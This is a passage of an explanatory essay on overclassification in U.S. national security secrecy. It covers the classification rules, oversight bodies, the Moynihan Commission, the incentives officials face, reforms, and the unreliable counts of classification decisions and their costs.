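# The measured costs of overclassification in the United States, and what they imply for classifying AI research

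## How the United States classifies information and what counts as overclassification

In the United States, classified information is information that the executive branch has marked Confidential, Secret or Top Secret because its release could damage national security. To see it, a person must hold a security clearance (the government's finding, after an investigation, that it can trust that person with secrets), sign a nondisclosure agreement, and need the information for official work. Overclassification is the use of these markings where the rules do not call for them, whether on information that needs no protection, at too high a level, or for too long. People have complained about overclassification for nearly as long as the system has existed, but fewer have tried to measure it, and their results depend heavily on how they defined it.

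Presidents have set almost all of the classification rules. *Managing Secrecy* (Relyea, 1998), a report for the Congressional Research Service, traces the rules from armed forces regulations of 1912, through Franklin Roosevelt's first presidential order in 1940, to a 1951 order that let civilian agencies classify too. Orders from Eisenhower's to Carter's narrowed what officials could keep secret, but Reagan's 1982 order widened it again and urged classifiers to choose secrecy when in doubt. Congress has mostly legislated on limited parts of the system, most importantly nuclear weapons information, called Restricted Data, which the Atomic Energy Act makes secret from the moment it exists.

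*Executive Order 13526*, issued by President Obama in 2009, still sets the rules for classification. In August 2026, Michael Thomas, director of the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), wrote in ISOO's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* that these rules "are defined by Executive Order 13526". No replacement had appeared by late November.

### The damage standard

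An official may classify information only if four conditions hold. The official must have original classification authority, the written power to decide for the first time that something is secret. The information must belong to the government, be produced by or for it, or be under its control. It must fall into one of eight subject categories, among them military plans, cryptology, foreign relations, and scientific or economic matters relating to national security. The official must also judge that unauthorized disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and be able to identify or describe the damage.

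The classification level depends on the expected damage. Information is Confidential if the expected harm is "damage", Secret if it is "serious damage", and Top Secret if it is "exceptionally grave damage". The order defines damage as harm to the national defense or foreign relations of the United States, but it doesn't define "serious" or "exceptionally grave" and gives no examples. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* (2026), Lauren Harper still wants Congress to have the phrase "damage to the national security" strictly defined. Harper blames the lack of objective standards for cases in which the State Department clears a document for release and the CIA overrules it.

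The order's written rules favor openness. Officials must leave information unclassified if they have significant doubt about whether to classify it, and must choose the lower level if they have significant doubt about which level applies. They may not classify information to hide lawbreaking or inefficiency, to spare an agency embarrassment, or to restrain competition. But the rules on doubt give no one a right to go to court, so their effect depends on the officials who apply them and the bodies that check those officials.

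### From one decision to many documents

Suppose a new Air Force radar can detect a low-flying missile at a certain distance. In 2026 a program official with original classification authority decides that an enemy who knew that distance could do serious damage, and classifies it Secret. The official must also set an end date. If the official can't identify an earlier date or event, the default is 10 years, but the official may set a term of up to 25 years if the information is sensitive enough. Only information that would reveal human intelligence sources or key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction can start with a longer term. The document then carries its classification level, the official's identity, the end date and a short reason for the classification.

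The agency next enters the decision in a classification guide, a written list of what is secret in a given field, at which level and for how long. A guide might have one line for the radar's range, one for its frequency and one for its cost. In fiscal year 2024, inspectors examined nine guides from the Commerce Department, the State Department and the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA. ISOO's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025) found all but one deficient in some required element. Two did not give a level for each item. Three lacked specific reasons or were so loosely worded that readers had to make the classification decision themselves.

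An engineer at a contractor later writes a test report that mentions the range. The engineer looks up the range in the guide, marks that paragraph Secret and cites the guide as the source. This is derivative classification, and it doesn't require original classification authority. The engineer does not reconsider whether disclosure would do serious damage, because the order obliges derivative classifiers to respect the original decision. A budget analyst then summarizes the test report, and a colonel puts the summary into a briefing. A new document that draws on several classified sources stays classified for the longest duration specified by any of them.

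A single original classification decision made in 2026 can govern thousands of documents by 2030, and any error in it can be repeated in all of them. Derivative decisions outnumbered original ones by more than 800 to one in 2017, the last year for which the Knight First Amendment Institute piece reports government-wide counts.

The range can become public in several ways. If the official chose 2036 as the declassification date, the range is declassified then. Records of permanent historical value are declassified automatically at the end of their 25th year, whether or not anyone has reviewed them. An agency can ask to exempt records on listed grounds, including harm to the use of state-of-the-art technology in a weapon system, which would apply to the radar. Exempted records are declassified at 50 years, or at 75 in narrower cases, and keeping them classified longer requires special approval.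 Before any of these dates, a member of the public may request a review of a particular document, which the order calls mandatory declassification review. If the document contains another agency's classified information, that agency must review its part.

### Who oversees the system

ISOO, part of the National Archives, writes the binding directives that put the order into practice, inspects agencies and reports to the President each year. Its director can require an agency to declassify information that was classified in violation of the order. The agency may appeal to the President, and the information stays classified during the appeal. ISOO cannot punish violations itself. It reports them to the agency concerned, which decides what to do about its own employee. In fiscal year 2024, ISOO's inspectors visited only five agencies and read only 161 classified documents.

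Appeals go to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel (ISCAP). The State, Defense and Justice departments, the National Archives, the Director of National Intelligence and the National Security Advisor each have a seat, and the CIA may also vote when a case involves its information. The panel rules on refusals to declassify a requested document and on challenges from cleared officials who think a marking is wrong. It also approves or rejects exemptions from automatic release. Its declassification rulings bind the whole government, and only the President can overturn them.

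This power is strong, but the panel uses it slowly. Thomas said the panel had a backlog of more than 1,200 appeals in August 2026, over half of which had reached it because an agency missed its own deadline. The procedures he signed that month let the panel vote to send those cases back to the agencies for a decision.

The Public Interest Declassification Board (PIDB), which Congress provided for in a 2000 law, can only advise. The PIDB (2026) describes its core function as advising Congress and the President on classification, declassification and public access to historically valuable records. It has nine members, according to the PIDB's *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026), and ISOO's director serves as executive secretary of both the PIDB and ISCAP.

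### The Moynihan Commission

In 1994 Congress ordered its first inquiry into government secrecy in almost forty years. The Commission on Protecting and Reducing Government Secrecy (1997) is better known as the Moynihan Commission, after its chairman, Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan, a New York Democrat. Its vice chairman was Larry Combest, a Republican congressman from Texas. President Clinton appointed four of the twelve members, and the Speaker of the House, the House minority leader and the Senate's majority and minority leaders appointed two each. The commission's membership makes it hard to dismiss as hostile to secrecy. Members included Jesse Helms, one of the Senate's most conservative Republicans, John Deutch, then Director of Central Intelligence, and Martin Faga, who had run the agency that operates American spy satellites.

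The Commission on Protecting and Reducing Government Secrecy had a mandate to reduce the volume of classified information and thereby better protect the rest. It concluded in its *Overview* that the system "neither protects nor releases national security information particularly well". It saw the two failures as connected, because people who handle large amounts of secret material, much of it harmless, grow careless with all of it. Justice Potter Stewart had earlier made the same point, remarking that when everything is classified, nothing is.

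The commissioners saw value in secrecy. They credited it with protecting the Allied codebreaking programs of the Second World War and Nixon's opening to China, and they pointed to the spy Aldrich Ames as proof that losing secrets can get people killed. Their central finding was a judgment rather than a measurement, and they reached it over 13 meetings with the help of witnesses and staff.

In the mid-1990s, 71 percent of classified information was Secret, 20 percent Confidential and 9 percent Top Secret, which suggests that officials faced with three vague standards choose the middle one. Yet the Moynihan Commission's *Rethinking Classification* reported no evidence that having fewer levels would reduce the number of secrets, and warned against expecting much from redrawn subject categories alone. The initial decision whether to classify at all mattered most. The commission found that classifiers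 weighed the benefits of secrecy without giving equal weight to its costs.

The commission's main remedy was a statute. It argued that secrecy had become a form of regulation in which the executive branch both wrote the rules and decided what they covered. A law would set the governing principles, chiefly that officials classify information only when they can show a need for secrecy, while the President would still choose the categories. The members of Congress on the commission introduced the proposal in both houses as the Government Secrecy Act. The objections Relyea listed were a nebulous standard, a larger role for Congress, and uncertainty for the people who would have to manage the change. The bill never became law, and classification outside the nuclear field still rests on an executive order, which the next president can rewrite without Congress.

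### Four errors under one name

Overclassification has no settled official definition. Obama's order requires training in how to avoid it and a secure channel for complaints about it, but the 47 terms the order defines do not include it. In practice, people use the word for several different mistakes, which the radar can illustrate.

Some information is classified unnecessarily. If the test report's paragraph on that day's weather is marked Secret, but the weather reveals nothing about the radar, the marking fails the damage test and the paragraph should never have been classified. Most people mean this kind of case when they say the government classifies too much.

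Sometimes information needs protection but is classified at too high a level. Suppose the official had marked the range Top Secret when its disclosure would do only serious damage. This would not reduce public access, since the public could not have read a Secret document either. But fewer people in the government and at its contractors could read it, because fewer of them hold the higher clearance.

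A correct marking can also become wrong over time. Suppose the Air Force scraps the radar in 2035, when every rival already has a better one. The order requires declassification as soon as information stops meeting the standard, but the guide still lists 2051 as the declassification date, and so does every document that copied it. The rule that a new document takes the longest duration among its sources also tends to keep information classified for too long.

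A document can be properly classified but incorrectly marked, for example if it lacks its list of sources or names the wrong classifier. Such errors dominate the best-known inspection results. About a third of the documents that ISOO read in fiscal year 2024 had some discrepancy, and the most common was a missing source list. That figure measures how carefully documents are marked, not the share that should have been public. The two problems do overlap, since the inspectors also found documents with the wrong classification duration. Inspectors also look for information classified too low as well as too high.

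The discussion so far applies the standard in Obama's order. The Moynihan Commission favored a more demanding one, under which information should be disclosed wherever the costs of keeping it secret outweigh the benefits. Under the order, information that meets the damage test normally stays secret, and officials weigh the public interest against the damage only in exceptional cases. A document can therefore be properly classified under the order but overclassified by the commission's standard. Officials who say that half of all secrets are unnecessary may be using either standard, and they seldom specify which.

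### Total cost and avoidable cost

The financial cost of overclassification is only the part of classification spending that the government would save if no information were classified unnecessarily. Total spending includes vetting people, guarding buildings, running separate computer networks and reviewing old records. Most of it would continue even if every marking were correct, because properly classified information also needs protection.

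The avoidable cost of overclassification depends on where the needlessly classified documents are kept, so it cannbe calculated by multiplying total spending on classification by an average error rate. Suppose a laboratory spends $1 million a year on a guarded vault holding 1,000 documents, 500 of which should be open. Releasing the 500 would not save $500,000, because the laboratory would still need the vault and the guard. It would save perhaps a little handling and some later review. If the 500 had filled a second vault of their own, releasing them would save everything spent on that vault.

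The savings from correcting a classification error also depend on the kind of error. Lowering a document from Top Secret to Secret saves only the difference in cost between the two levels of protection. Releasing a document on time saves only the cost of storing and reviewing it for extra years, and adding a missing source list saves almost nothing.

The same test applies to losses that never appear in a budget. If a scientist spends a year repeating an experiment because the earlier result was secret, that year is lost to overclassification only if the result should have been open. Otherwise it was lost to protecting something that needed protection, and the question is whether the protection was worth it. Simple proportions would also understate the damage from overclassification if the commission was right that unnecessary secrets make people careless with real ones, because part of that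 damage would be leaks of properly classified information.

Government accounts do little to separate the cost of necessary classification from the cost of overclassification. In 1993 the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, found the costs of protecting classified information mixed in with other security spending. Obama's order requires agencies to track the cost of carrying it out and report the figure to ISOO. It does not require them to report how much of the money went to protecting information that should have been open, and an agency that could identify such information would have to declassify it at once.

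## Why officials classify more than they need to

An official who lets a real secret out can lose their job or face prosecution, while one who marks a harmless document Secret will probably face no consequences. Goitein and Shapiro (2011) explained overclassification by this imbalance in *Reducing Overclassification Through Accountability*, written for the Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute at New York University's law school. They argued that changing the written rules would achieve little while officials had so many reasons to classify and so few not to.

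### Punishment for one kind of mistake

In 1956 a Defense Department committee under Charles Coolidge found that a subordinate who released sensitive information might face severe criticism, while superiors rarely criticized anyone for protecting too much. In 2013 officials in several parts of the Justice Department told its inspector general that when in doubt they would most likely classify, which is the reverse of what Obama's order requires. Some said that overclassifying had no consequences. Their answers appear in the Council of the Inspectors General on Integrity and Efficiency's *Summary Report of Inspectors General Efforts* (2019), which combines findings from inspectors general at 13 agencies.

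Officials can be punished for classifying information needlessly, and presidents have made the penalties tougher. Nixon's executive order provided for reprimands in cases of repeated abuse. Carter's added suspension and removal for officials who overclassified knowingly, and Obama's also covers negligence. Yet Goitein and Shapiro found no sign that anyone had ever lost a job, or the authority to classify, for overclassification.

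Agencies also had little chance of catching officials who overclassified. Of 18 agencies that ISOO visited in fiscal year 2005, seven had no self-inspection program and another seven had programs that never looked at classified documents. J. William Leonard, then ISOO's director, told WNYC Studios in 2006 that agencies rightly act against people who leak but sometimes do nothing about people who restrict information improperly.

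The harm from needless secrecy is also harder to trace. Investigators may be able to identify the official who approved a release that led to an attack, but if an unnecessary marking slows a hundred analysts a little, no one is likely to connect the delay with the person who applied the marking.

Colleagues could correct some of these mistakes, since the order expects people with clearances to challenge markings they think are wrong. Goitein and Shapiro counted only 722 formal challenges in fiscal year 2010, against nearly 77 million classification decisions. They calculated that even if only a tenth of those decisions were wrong, employees formally challenged about one in 10,000 of the wrong ones. A challenger had to go to an official with original classification authority, who might have made the decision. Informal questions are probably more common. In a 2016 Defense Department survey,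 135 of 1,988 classifiers said they had questioned a classification level, formally or informally.

### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an official has written a document with a 0.1 percent chance of harming the country if it is left unclassified, and that the blame for that harm would be as bad for the official as 1,000 hours of extra work. The official's expected loss from leaving the document unclassified is then one hour of work. Classifying it takes one minute, so the official classifies it.

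For the country as a whole, the harm would be equivalent to losing 2,000 hours, so the expected loss from leaving the document open is two hours. But marking it classified takes five hours of other people's time, spent storing it securely, getting permission to see it and reviewing it years later. Classifying the document therefore uses three more hours than it is expected to save.

The official in this example classifies too much only because other people lose the five hours. The official doesn't exaggerate the danger, and has only half as much stake in preventing harm as the country does.

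The two sets of costs also produce different thresholds for marking a document. The official gains from marking any document whose chance of doing harm is above one in 60,000, because one minute is a 60,000th of 1,000 hours. The country gains only if the chance is above about one in 400. Officials therefore mark documents between those two thresholds when they should not.

Small changes in procedure would not close this gap. If the marking took ten minutes instead of one, the official's threshold would rise only to one in 6,000. If auditors instead checked one marking in 100 and penalized the needless ones, the penalty would have to exceed about 98 hours to persuade the official to leave this document open. If they checked only one in 10,000, it would have to exceed 9,800 hours, nearly ten times what the official would lose if the document did harm. Severe penalties in the rules therefore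 have little effect when auditors check few markings.

### Marking by habit

In practice, officials don't do this calculation, and many classify without making a decision at all. When staff of the Moynihan Commission asked at agency briefings why certain slides were classified, the answers included "I'm not sure" and "This is just the way we prepare our materials."

The commission also found a memo telling an intelligence agency's employees about a "family day", when relatives could visit. The agency had marked it Confidential because the person who signed it was under cover. Without the signer's name, the memo would have been unclassified. Another agency classified the entire agenda for a meeting with the commission because one word, which wasn't important to the topic, revealed a classified relationship. Both agencies had something real to protect, but they could have removed it instead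 of classifying the whole document.

Leonard described the same habit in 2006, after auditing records that agencies had withdrawn from the public shelves of the National Archives. The contents of many were unclassified, and agencies had withheld them only because a CIA official's name appeared on the copy line. In many cases the CIA had already disclosed that the person worked there.

Deciding whether to classify a document takes judgment, but marking it classified takes almost no effort. Goitein and Shapiro noted that an original classifier didn't have to write down what damage disclosure would do, and could simply cite one of the executive order's categories as the reason for classifying. A derivative classifier could cite an entire classification guide, perhaps hundreds of pages long, without naming the relevant paragraph. Former officials in the Office of the Secretary of Defense admitted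 that, under tight deadlines, they had classified almost everything they wrote before a decision was made.

Software can apply classification markings automatically. In 2013 the Energy Department's inspector general found a classified email system that labeled every message Secret and Restricted Data, whatever it contained. The Defense Department's inspector general blamed many wrongly marked emails on default settings that users accepted without thinking, though the same office later partly credited marking tools for a fall in errors. A well-designed prompt can also discourage classification. In the 1990s, National Security Council staff could not send or print an internal email until they had certified whether it needed classification. A former official told the Moynihan Commission that this had helped reduce classification there.

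Much of the remaining overclassification comes from copying. Derivative decisions, which carry existing classifications into new documents, made up 94 percent of all classification decisions in the six years before the commission reported. The Treasury's inspector general suggested in 2013 that some employees did not realize that replying to or forwarding a classified email counted as a classification decision. In fiscal year 2024, ISOO went to inspect hundreds of classified documents that one agency had reported creating, and found that most were email replies or forwards.

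Imprecise classification guides make copying more harmful. State Department criteria quoted by Goitein and Shapiro called for classifying information about international disputes if its release might "inflame emotions, or otherwise prejudice U.S. interests". Almost any frank diplomatic report could meet that test. Of 129 derivative classifiers whom the Defense Department's inspector general surveyed, 60 percent had seen similar information classified at different levels. The Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Intelligence Agencies Rethink Classification Policy* quoted a January 2008 internal intelligence review that also found "wide variance in application of classification levels".

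Some officials classify information because they see no other dependable way to protect it. The Moynihan Commission counted at least 52 markings for sensitive but unclassified information, and agencies had little agreement on how to handle them. Some officials admitted classifying information improperly because they didn't trust other agencies to protect it otherwise.

### Secrecy as an advantage

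Secrecy can also benefit the officials who impose it. A general once told an expert on government secrecy that he read only documents marked Top Secret. A retired intelligence official said that unclassified papers went to the bottom of the pile and that a higher marking raised the author's standing. Officials who want their papers read therefore have a reason to classify them at a higher level.

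Agencies also use classification against each other. Former intelligence officers told *The Washington Post* that the CIA had moved some of its most sensitive information to a higher level so that staff at the National Counterterrorism Center, which belonged to a different agency, could not see it. A former CIA official described doing the same to individual critics. If someone tries to block an operation, the official said, "you classify it" and put it in a channel the critic can't read.

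Officials have also classified information to avoid embarrassment. In 1947 an Atomic Energy Commission official gave instructions to classify documents about radiation experiments on humans if the documents might hurt public opinion or lead to lawsuits. In the 1950s the government used money that Congress had provided for military cargo planes to turn the planes into plush passenger aircraft, and classified photographs of them. A congressman who wrote to ask about the conversion found that someone had stamped his letter Secret.

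The ban on such classification in Obama's order depends on the classifier's intent, so a violation is hard to prove when the official can offer any plausible security reason.

No one knows how often officials classify information mainly to avoid embarrassment or protect their turf. Erwin Griswold, who as Solicitor General had asked the Supreme Court to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, later wrote that classifiers' main concern was embarrassment. A former national security official from the Reagan administration blamed turf protection for as much as 90 percent of classification. Neither man based his claim on a count. Scandals attract more investigation than routine overmarking, so the published examples probably make deliberate concealment look more common than it is.

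### What reforms have changed

One reform cut the number of officials with original classification authority, which is the power to classify new information. Almost 60,000 officials had it in the early 1970s. That number fell to fewer than 5,400 by 1995, 2,378 by fiscal year 2010, and 1,661 by fiscal year 2024, a total drop of about 97 percent. Many had held the authority as a mark of status, and the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) believes that many who still have it don't need it. At one agency ISOO inspected in fiscal year 2024, none of the four officials with the authority had made a classification or declassification decision in nearly 15 years.

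Cutting the number of officials with original classification authority removed few opportunities to overclassify, because anyone with a clearance can still classify derivatively. Complaints also continued. The director of the Information Security Oversight Office called overclassification a longstanding systemic issue in his August 2025 letter to the President, and the Public Interest Declassification Board made it a priority for 2025. However, complaints are a poor measure of how much overclassification remains, since people may object just as strongly to a smaller problem.

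Congress tried a different approach with the Reducing Over-Classification Act of 2010. The law let agencies pay cash awards for accurate classification, and it required inspectors general to examine their agencies' practices by September 2013 and again by September 2016. The 13 inspectors general covered by the 2019 summary reported some progress:

| Problem | Agencies in 2013 | Agencies in 2016 |
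|---|---|---|
| Had not adopted the required policies | 5 | 2 |
| Did not fully follow or administer the rules | 11 | 7 |
| Had weaknesses in training derivative classifiers | 9 | 3 |
| Had weaknesses in inspecting themselves | 10 | 10 |

Some of the improvement may reflect the many questions that inspectors left unaddressed in the second round. Results also varied between agencies. Homeland Security did well, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *IG Says Homeland Security Secrecy Program is in Good Shape* (2013). The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General (2013) found that the department had suitable policies but had not administered them effectively. Several agencies refused to release their reports, according to the Huffington Post (2014). The refusals were "a neat illustration of the problem", said Steven Aftergood, who directed the Federation of American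 Scientists' work on secrecy.

The 2010 law did little to change the incentives. No inspector general reported that an agency had paid a cash award for accurate classification or punished anyone for a bad decision. Some agencies may have done so, because the summary's table has no entry on rewards or sanctions for any of the 13 agencies. Writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute in September 2026, Harper recommended awards for employees who successfully challenge a marking, which the law already allows. Harper also proposed financial penalties for the leaders of agencies that habitually overclassify, which would go further.

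Obama's order also required agencies to review their classification guides periodically. In the first round, which ended in 2012, 25 agencies reviewed 3,103 guides and canceled or consolidated 869 of them, according to the National Archives. The effect on secrecy is less clear. The Federation of American Scientists' *Fundamental Review Yields Reduction in Scope of Secrecy* treated the cancellation of an early batch of 82 Defense Department guides as a real reduction in what officials could keep secret. But the Federation's *DoD Reports “Impressive Strides” in Updating Classification* pointed out that canceling some later guides might make no practical difference, because no one was using them. Agencies can also consolidate guides without releasing any information.

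Agencies repeated the exercise in 2017, and at least the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (2022) did so again five years later. Yet eight of the nine guides that ISOO examined in fiscal year 2024 were still deficient. Two lacked a signature or the name of the proper official, and one did not properly specify when information should be declassified. Nine guides are a small sample, and a missing signature doesn't mean that information was classified unnecessarily. Loose wording that leaves the decision to the reader matters more, because a reader in doubt has good reason to classify. Even a sound guide may have little effect. At one agency whose guide met the rules, none of the employees ISOO interviewed used it or knew that it existed.

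The White House began a broader review in June 2022, when National Security Council staff sent agencies a memorandum about overhauling the rules for classified and sensitive unclassified information. The work continued through 2024. ISOO took part and reported that it had identified important improvements but produced no new policies. Meanwhile, many agencies slowed or paused adopting a standard system for sensitive unclassified information because they expected new rules. That system might have given officials the dependable alternative to classification that some lacked in the 1990s.

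The limited results fit the incentive explanation, since most of these reforms did little to change what officials personally risk by classifying or not classifying information. They don't prove it, because habit and poor classification guides could have produced the same results. Goitein and Shapiro proposed a more direct test, a pilot project at one or more agencies. Officials would explain each classification decision on a short electronic form, and inspectors general would audit individual classifiers. Those with repeated poor results would face escalating consequences. Derivative classifiers would not be punished for leaving information unmarked when its status was unclear.

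### The case for caution

Officials who classify heavily may have good reasons. Goitein and Shapiro acknowledged that releasing properly classified information can do extraordinary harm, sometimes including deaths. When officials are unsure how much harm a release could do, they have reason to keep the document secret at first, because they can declassify it later but can't undo a release.

The result of the worked example depends heavily on the estimate of possible harm. If that harm were equivalent to 20,000 hours instead of 2,000, the expected loss from leaving the document open would be 20 hours, and a marking that took up five hours of other people's time would be worthwhile. An outsider who sees only that most classified documents look harmless could miss the rare one that justifies the caution.

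Harmless facts can become dangerous in combination. A fuel order, a travel schedule and a request to close a road might each reveal nothing, but together could reveal the date and place of a weapons test. In 1986 the government worried that adversaries could use databases to assemble sensitive technical information from unclassified sources. It proposed a new category of protected information, then dropped the idea after an outcry over government control of commercial databases. An official who judges each document alone may underestimate the risk of combining them. In the example, raising the chance of harm from 0.1 to 0.3 percent would justify the marking.

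Some official reviewers have concluded that the system works, contrary to the usual complaint of overclassification. In 1995 the Defense Department's inspector general called the department's classification process "fundamentally sound" and denied that needless classification explained the size of its secret holdings. This finding is significant because the department was one of the two largest classifiers.

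The argument about combinations is hard to limit, because almost any fact could reveal something sensitive when combined with others. The Moynihan Commission found that agencies had classified logistical and administrative information about weapons systems even when its release was unlikely to do any damage. Obama's order is narrower. It lets an agency classify a compilation of unclassified facts, without classifying each fact, if the combination reveals something that meets the damage standard.

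The argument from irreversibility also depends on someone reconsidering the marking later. But a document may stay secret for 25 years or more without anyone reviewing it, and the official who marked it has no particular reason to go back to it.

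## How much is classified and what the system costs in money

From 1980 to 2017, ISOO collected yearly figures on how often federal officials classified something, and from the mid-1990s it also estimated what the system cost. Most public statements about the size of the secrecy system rely on these two series. Agencies reported their own figures, often by extrapolating from a small sample. The counting rules also changed over time, so some of the steepest rises and falls came from new rules rather than real changes.

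### What counts as a decision

Every autumn, agencies reported on a form how many times their staff had decided to classify information as Confidential, Secret or Top Secret that year. They listed original and derivative decisions separately. ISOO added up the numbers and sent the totals to the President.

The totals count classification decisions, so a two-line email and a 900-page weapons manual each count once. If 40 people write memos that mention the range of the same radar, they make 40 derivative decisions about one fact. The totals therefore measure how often people apply markings, and they are a poor guide to how much information the public can't see. Agencies count declassification in pages, so no one can subtract releases from the totals to find how many secrets exist at a given time.

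Agencies didn't count most of these decisions. In 2016 William Cira, then ISOO's acting director, said in remarks published by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) that "an actual count is not feasible". ISOO suggested that agencies sample and extrapolate. An office might count the classified emails a few employees sent in two weeks, then multiply to cover all its employees and the whole year. Cira conceded that the method might seem crude and that almost no agency had a trained statistician to apply it. He defended it by saying that many agencies had used it consistently for a very long time.

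The totals would still show the trend if they were wrong by the same proportion every year, but Steven Aftergood of the Federation of American Scientists doubted that the agencies were consistent. *Number of New Secrets in 2016 At New Low* (Aftergood, 2017) described the totals as a compilation of dozens of estimates, made with sampling methods that differed and were not always reliable.

### How email changed the count

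Agencies reported about 3.5 million classification decisions of both kinds in 1995. They reported 5.8 million in fiscal year 1996, the first year under a new executive order from President Clinton, and 14.2 million in 2005.

Some of this growth may only mean that officials were writing more, since they make more derivative decisions when they write more documents about the same secrets. The Commission on Protecting and Reducing Government Secrecy cited an estimate that the amount of available information in the United States would grow nineteenfold between 1992 and 2000.

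Email then made the figures hard to compare between agencies. ISOO at first wanted agencies to count only finished products that they meant to keep or distribute. It later accepted that some emails met that test, but agencies interpreted the change differently. In 1997 the Defense Department accounted for 65 percent of classification activity, according to ISOO's *1997 Annual Report*. The CIA then learned to count electronic documents before most agencies did, and so appeared responsible for most derivative classification. ISOO knew from its other oversight work that this was false.

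For fiscal year 2009, ISOO told agencies to count classification decisions wherever they occurred, including in emails, web pages and instant messages. Agencies were to leave out emails that merely replied to or forwarded a classified message. The reported number of derivative decisions rose from 23.2 million to 54.7 million in one year. ISOO's *2009 Report to the President* attributed the increase largely to better reporting of existing activity.

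Some agencies could not apply the new rule immediately, and ISOO did not expect a stable baseline until 2011. Comparing a year before 2009 with a year after 2010 therefore shows little about whether secrecy grew.

| Fiscal year | Original decisions | Derivative decisions | Derivative decisions per original one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 167,840 | about 3.3 million | about 20 |
| 1996 | 105,163 | 5.7 million | 54 |
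| 2005 | 258,633 | 13.9 million | 54 |
| 2008 | 203,541 | 23.2 million | 114 |
| 2009 | 183,224 | 54.7 million | 298 |
| 2014 | 46,800 | 77.5 million | 1,656 |
| 2016 | 39,240 | 55.2 million | 1,407 |

The last two rows use ISOO totals relayed by the librarian Gary Price in *NARA’s Information Security Oversight Office Releases Annual Report to the President (FY2014)* (Price, 2015) and *National Archives* (Price, 2017). ISOO gave the 2016 derivative total as 55,206,368, which is far more precise than its sampling could justify.

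The new rule may also have raised the apparent share of secrets that are Top Secret. In the mid-1990s, 9 percent of classified information was Top Secret. In 2009, 35 percent of derivative decisions, or 19.1 million, were Top Secret. Officials may have become more willing to use the highest level, but part of the difference probably comes from counting the everyday email of people who work on Top Secret networks.

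### Whether there are fewer new secrets

Original classification decisions fell 92 percent, from 511,868 in 1991 to 39,240 in 2016. ISOO calls these decisions the only new secrets, so the decline suggests much greater openness. Aftergood thought at least the later part of the decline probably reflected a real reduction in secrecy under Obama, if errors in the data had stayed roughly constant. He also warned that a simple count gives a trivial technical detail the same weight as a secret of great political importance.

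However, an agency can make fewer original classification decisions without making anything public. Suppose the Air Force has no classification guide for a radar, so an official has to decide that each new report on it is Secret. Once the Air Force writes a guide, the official cites it instead. The same information stays secret, but each report now counts as a derivative decision. ISOO wanted agencies to make this change, and argued in 2009 that there should be little original classification because agencies should be relying on their guides.

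The agency figures for that year suggest that much of the total depended on such habits. The Army reported 75,080 original decisions, the State Department 55,224 and the Justice Department 48,950, together 98 percent of the government's total. The CIA reported four, but it very likely had more new secrets than that. The likely explanation is that it worked almost entirely from guides, while the other three recorded routine markings as new decisions. ISOO itself questioned whether many of the decisions were truly original. A change of practice in those three departments could have produced most of the later decline.

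In 2016 the State Department's inspector general found that the department's email marking tool let users identify themselves as original classifiers even if they lacked that authority. The department had reported 18,252 original decisions for 2014, or 39 percent of the government's total of 46,800. As a result of the flaw, some of those may have been derivative decisions that users had labeled wrongly.

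Guides and email rules therefore partly explain why there were about 1,400 derivative decisions for each original one in 2016. The ratio fell to somewhat more than 800 to one in 2017, as original decisions rose again. Even at that ratio, counting only original decisions leaves out nearly all classification activity.

### How the State Department got its numbers

In 2013, State Department inspectors found that the department's intelligence bureau had overestimated the number of its classified emails by as much as four times. As a result, the department had reported up to 2.4 million too many classification decisions for 2011.

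The State Department Office of Inspector General's *Compliance Follow-up Review of the Department of State’s Implementation of Executive Order* (2016) examined the department's figures for 2014. The department had reported 210,846 classification decisions. Of these, 56,526 came from an archive of cables and emails that staff could count directly. The other 154,320, nearly three-quarters of the total, were the intelligence bureau's estimate of its own classified emails. Every Top Secret decision the department reported came from that estimate.

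To make the estimate, the bureau's technical staff chose a few people from about 600 users of its Top Secret system and counted their classified emails for two weeks in December 2014. They scaled the result up to all the users and multiplied it by 26 to cover a year.

A small sample makes such an estimate fragile. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the staff had chosen ten people. Each email they counted would add 1,560 to the annual estimate, because the count would be multiplied by 60 to cover all users and by 26 to cover every fortnight in the year. If one of the ten had sent 20 more emails than usual that fortnight, the estimate would rise by 31,200, about 15 percent of everything the department reported.

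No one could easily check the estimate, because the bureau kept no store of the emails. The office that filled in the form sent the estimate to ISOO without validating it. That office had asked only two sources for data, so the total left out classified documents created in the Secretary of State's office. Officials at the office that filled in the form said they had too few people for a full count, since the same staff handled public requests for records.

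The department's count of officials with original classification authority was also unreliable. It had reported 999 every year since 2011, but inspectors found 910 when they compared its outdated lists of authorized positions with personnel records.

The 2011 figure was millions too high, and the 2014 figure was too low because it left out whole offices. These errors barely affect the national total, since even 2.4 million decisions would be only about 3 percent of the nearly 77 million that agencies reported for 2010. But a fourfold error at one of the agencies that produce most of the count would badly distort the total. Cira wasn't surprised or much troubled by the findings, since the bureau had used a technique that ISOO recommended.

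### The end of the count

ISOO abandoned that technique two years later. On September 21, 2018, its next director, Mark Bradley, suspended the separate forms for classification decisions and costs. Bradley (2018), in *Reporting Waiver Granted for Fiscal Year (FY) 2018 Statistics*, described this as the first step in a multiyear effort to find more accurate and objective measures. Agencies still had to inspect their own classification programs and report what they found.

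ISOO's next annual report was 12 pages long, down from 69 the year before, and omitted both costs and the number of classification decisions, according to *ISOO's FY2018 Classification Report to the President*, a post on Unredacted, the blog of a private research group called the National Security Archive. ISOO's report on fiscal year 2024 gave the number of officials with original classification authority and the number of staff working on declassification, but still no total of classification decisions. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether officials classify more in 2026 than they did in 2017.

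Dropping the form was a reasonable response to bad data, but it also removed useful information. The old totals could at least show a large change at a single agency, and the inspectors at the State Department had a figure to check because the department had to report one.

### What the cost estimates include

Little of the reported spending goes to marking information as classified, according to FAS's *Costs of Secrecy Skyrocket*. Most goes to clearances, guards and computer security. The government reported spending $8.8 billion for fiscal year 2009, of which nearly $4.8 billion went to information security, according to Security Magazine.

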